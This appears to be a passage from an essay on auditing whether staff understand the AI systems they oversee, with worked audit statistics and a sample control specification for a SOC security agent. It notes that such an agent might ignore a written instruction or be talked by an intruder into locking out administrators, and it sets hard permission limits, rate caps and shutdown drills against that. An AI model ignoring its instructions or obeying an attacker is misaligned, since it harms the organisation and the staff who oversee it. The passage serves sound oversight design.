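If a quarter of contributions would fail and the company wants a 99 per cent chance of finding one, *n* is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or about 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so it needs 17. If only 5 per cent would fail, the result is 89.8, so it needs 90. Rounding up in the same way gives the figures that Bodkin and colleagues publish:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
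|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A small programme can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but may well miss a limited one. If 10 per cent of contributions would fail an audit, there is a 17 per cent chance that all 17 audited contributions pass (0.9¹⁷).

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they notice only 60 per cent, a true failure rate of 25 per cent looks like 15 per cent, and the number of audits needed rises from 17 to 29. For a small team, the formula overestimates the number needed. If three of a SOC's twelve analysts would fail, testing nine of them gives a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one who would. At that size, the SOC might as well test all twelve and find all three.

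### From an AI company to a bank or a SOC

Bodkin and colleagues say other organisations could use ideas from their audits, probably with less detailed expertise, but they leave the specifics to future research. At least four things would have to change.

A bank releases a new credit model perhaps once a year but makes lending decisions every day, so auditors would need to examine more than new models. They could question the developers when the model changes and question loan officers about a few refusals the officers approved in the past month.

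The rule that one knowledgeable person is enough also has to be stricter. A research team can usually wait until tomorrow for a colleague's answer, but an analyst alone at three in the morning can't, so each shift needs its own person who can pass the test. Auditors should also test what an analyst understands now, since she may have to act on it tonight. What she understood when her employer bought the agent matters less.

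A bank has to give a refused applicant the main reasons, so someone must be able to find them. The bank therefore can't excuse its staff from explaining model behaviour as readily as an AI company can. An auditor also shouldn't pass a loan officer who misjudged a borrower merely because she can describe exactly how she did so. When people make decisions about others, the examination has to cover the quality of their judgement as well as their ability to explain it.

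Finally, a SOC can't halt its work after a failure, because attacks will continue during the retest. It needs a fallback, such as fixed rules that people can read, or an agent that drafts reports but takes no action. A bank can stop its model from refusing applications automatically and send the ones it would have refused to experienced officers. This works only if the bank still employs enough of them.

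Organizations also need to find auditors. A large bank could use the staff who already validate its models, provided they did not help build the one in question. A company with a ten-person SOC can't spend 45 hours on each audit, but an experienced analyst from another firm could probably test someone on three recent alerts in an afternoon.

### A specification for one security agent

A company might let its agent isolate a laptop on its own but not disable an administrator account, which can control other people's machines. Staff can quickly reconnect a laptop, but disabling the wrong administrator account could lock out the people who have to repair the damage. An intruder could also trick the agent into locking them out.

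The company makes two people responsible. Ruth Keller leads the day shift in the SOC, and Owen Price is the engineer who manages the agent. Without help from any AI, they must be able to explain the following:

| | Ruth Keller, shift leader | Owen Price, engineer |
|---|---|---|
| **In depth** | Which log entries support an isolation, and what harmless activity could have produced them | Everything the agent's own account has permission to do, and what prevents it from disabling an administrator |
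| **In depth** | How to check that a request to reconnect a laptop comes from its owner and not from an intruder | How to cut off the agent, and what takes over when he does |
| **In general** | Which servers send no logs, and which kinds of alert the agent often gets wrong | How many laptops the agent wrongly isolated last quarter, and what the supplier's last update changed |
| **Not at all** | Why the language model chose one search over another | The same |

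To meet the first requirement, the agent's account must lack permission to disable administrators, and Price has to demonstrate this by trying to disable a test administrator from that account and failing. A written instruction to leave administrators alone isn't enough, because the agent might ignore it or an attacker might persuade the agent to.

The company also lets the agent isolate only six laptops an hour without approval, because that is as many as the analysts on shift can review. Two analysts work each shift, each can spend half of every hour on reviews, and a review takes ten minutes. The limit would slow the defence during a real outbreak, so Keller can lift it for an hour once she has looked at one of the cases herself.

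Twice a year, on a date that neither of them knows, a tester from outside the SOC runs a drill in two parts:

1. The agent is off. A test laptop contacts a server that the tester has marked as malicious, and somebody signs in from that laptop with a test administrator account. Within 20 minutes, Keller has to find and isolate the laptop, notice the sign-in and decide whether to disable the account. (Criminal groups took 29 minutes on average to spread in 2025.)
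2. The agent has isolated six test laptops, and only one of them has really been attacked. Price has five minutes to cut off the agent. He then lists everything it did in the past hour, while Keller works out which laptop should stay isolated.

If either of them fails, the agent loses permission to isolate laptops until they pass a new drill. Meanwhile, a fixed playbook isolates any laptop that contacts an address on the list of known malicious servers. The company still responds quickly to known threats but more slowly to unfamiliar ones. The slower response gives managers a good reason to train their staff, but also a reason to want easy drills, so the tester shouldn't report to the head of the SOC.

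Two people can't cover a 168-hour week. With 40-hour contracts and holidays, the company needs about five people for every post it staffs around the clock. Everyone who leads a shift therefore takes the same drill, and the agent may act alone only when someone who has passed is on duty and someone who can do Price's part is reachable. The company repeats the drill when the supplier replaces the model, because the new version may make different mistakes.

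The numbers in this example are judgment calls, and the company should adjust them after the first few drills. If everyone passes the first part in four minutes, that part is too easy to test their understanding.

### Box-ticking, scapegoats and faster rivals

Audits can turn into a routine that everyone passes. Bodkin and colleagues hope to prevent this with expert auditors, deep access and short notice. Follow-up questions should also help, since the team with the faulty scoring program would have passed a fixed questionnaire about its design. But an auditor who depends on the company for income has a reason not to fail anyone, and can instead give a conditional pass, which sets a deadline without the halt that follows a failure. A company that publishes its grades should therefore report conditional passes separately.

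The pilot would require two auditors to grade separately and agree at least 90 per cent of the time. That tests whether the criteria are clear, but two equally lenient auditors would also agree. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if a pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff were excellent or the audit was weak. One way to find out would be to audit an employee who has had a day to read about the system but has never worked on it. If the employee passes, the auditors aren't measuring the understanding they claim to measure.

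The worry about scapegoats is harder to answer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person protects the system and the company behind it. A loan officer who has to sign 480 refusals in a day is in that position.

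Bodkin and colleagues reply that their auditors examine only what contributors ought to understand, that the team answers collectively, and that the company must not punish anyone for the result. The executive in charge has to fix the problem. These protections are sensible, but an audit could still make a scapegoat more convincing. Once Keller passes the audit, her employer has a written record that she understood the agent. If an intruder later gets past her on a night when she is handling 300 alerts alone, a lawyer could use that record against her.

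Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An audit tests only her epistemic access, so the company should also record how many decisions she had to review that night, how long she had been working and what she had permission to stop. If those records show that nobody could have done the job, whoever arranged it is responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to its crash than people who had such a choice. This suggests that people notice when their control is only nominal, though their feelings don't settle who was responsible.

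The last objection is that a rival who skips all this will move faster. A SOC would lose little speed, because audits and drills take place outside the response to an attack. They also take up only a modest amount of working time. Suppose an analyst works 1,700 hours a year and the agent saves her a fifth of that, or 340 hours. Working without the agent for half a day a month and doing two half-day drills a year would take 56 hours, so her employer would keep about five-sixths of the saving.

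The halt is much more expensive than the examination. A bank that delays a new credit model for two months may lose customers to a competitor that never checked whether its own staff understood its model. Managers will press hardest for leniency when a halt is due, and a voluntary scheme may not withstand that pressure. Bodkin and colleagues consider binding rules for all competitors the strongest protection. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though neither promise includes testing what employees understand. Until a regulator requires such tests, a bank can make a halt less costly by examining its staff while it is still testing the model, so there is time to close any gap before launch.
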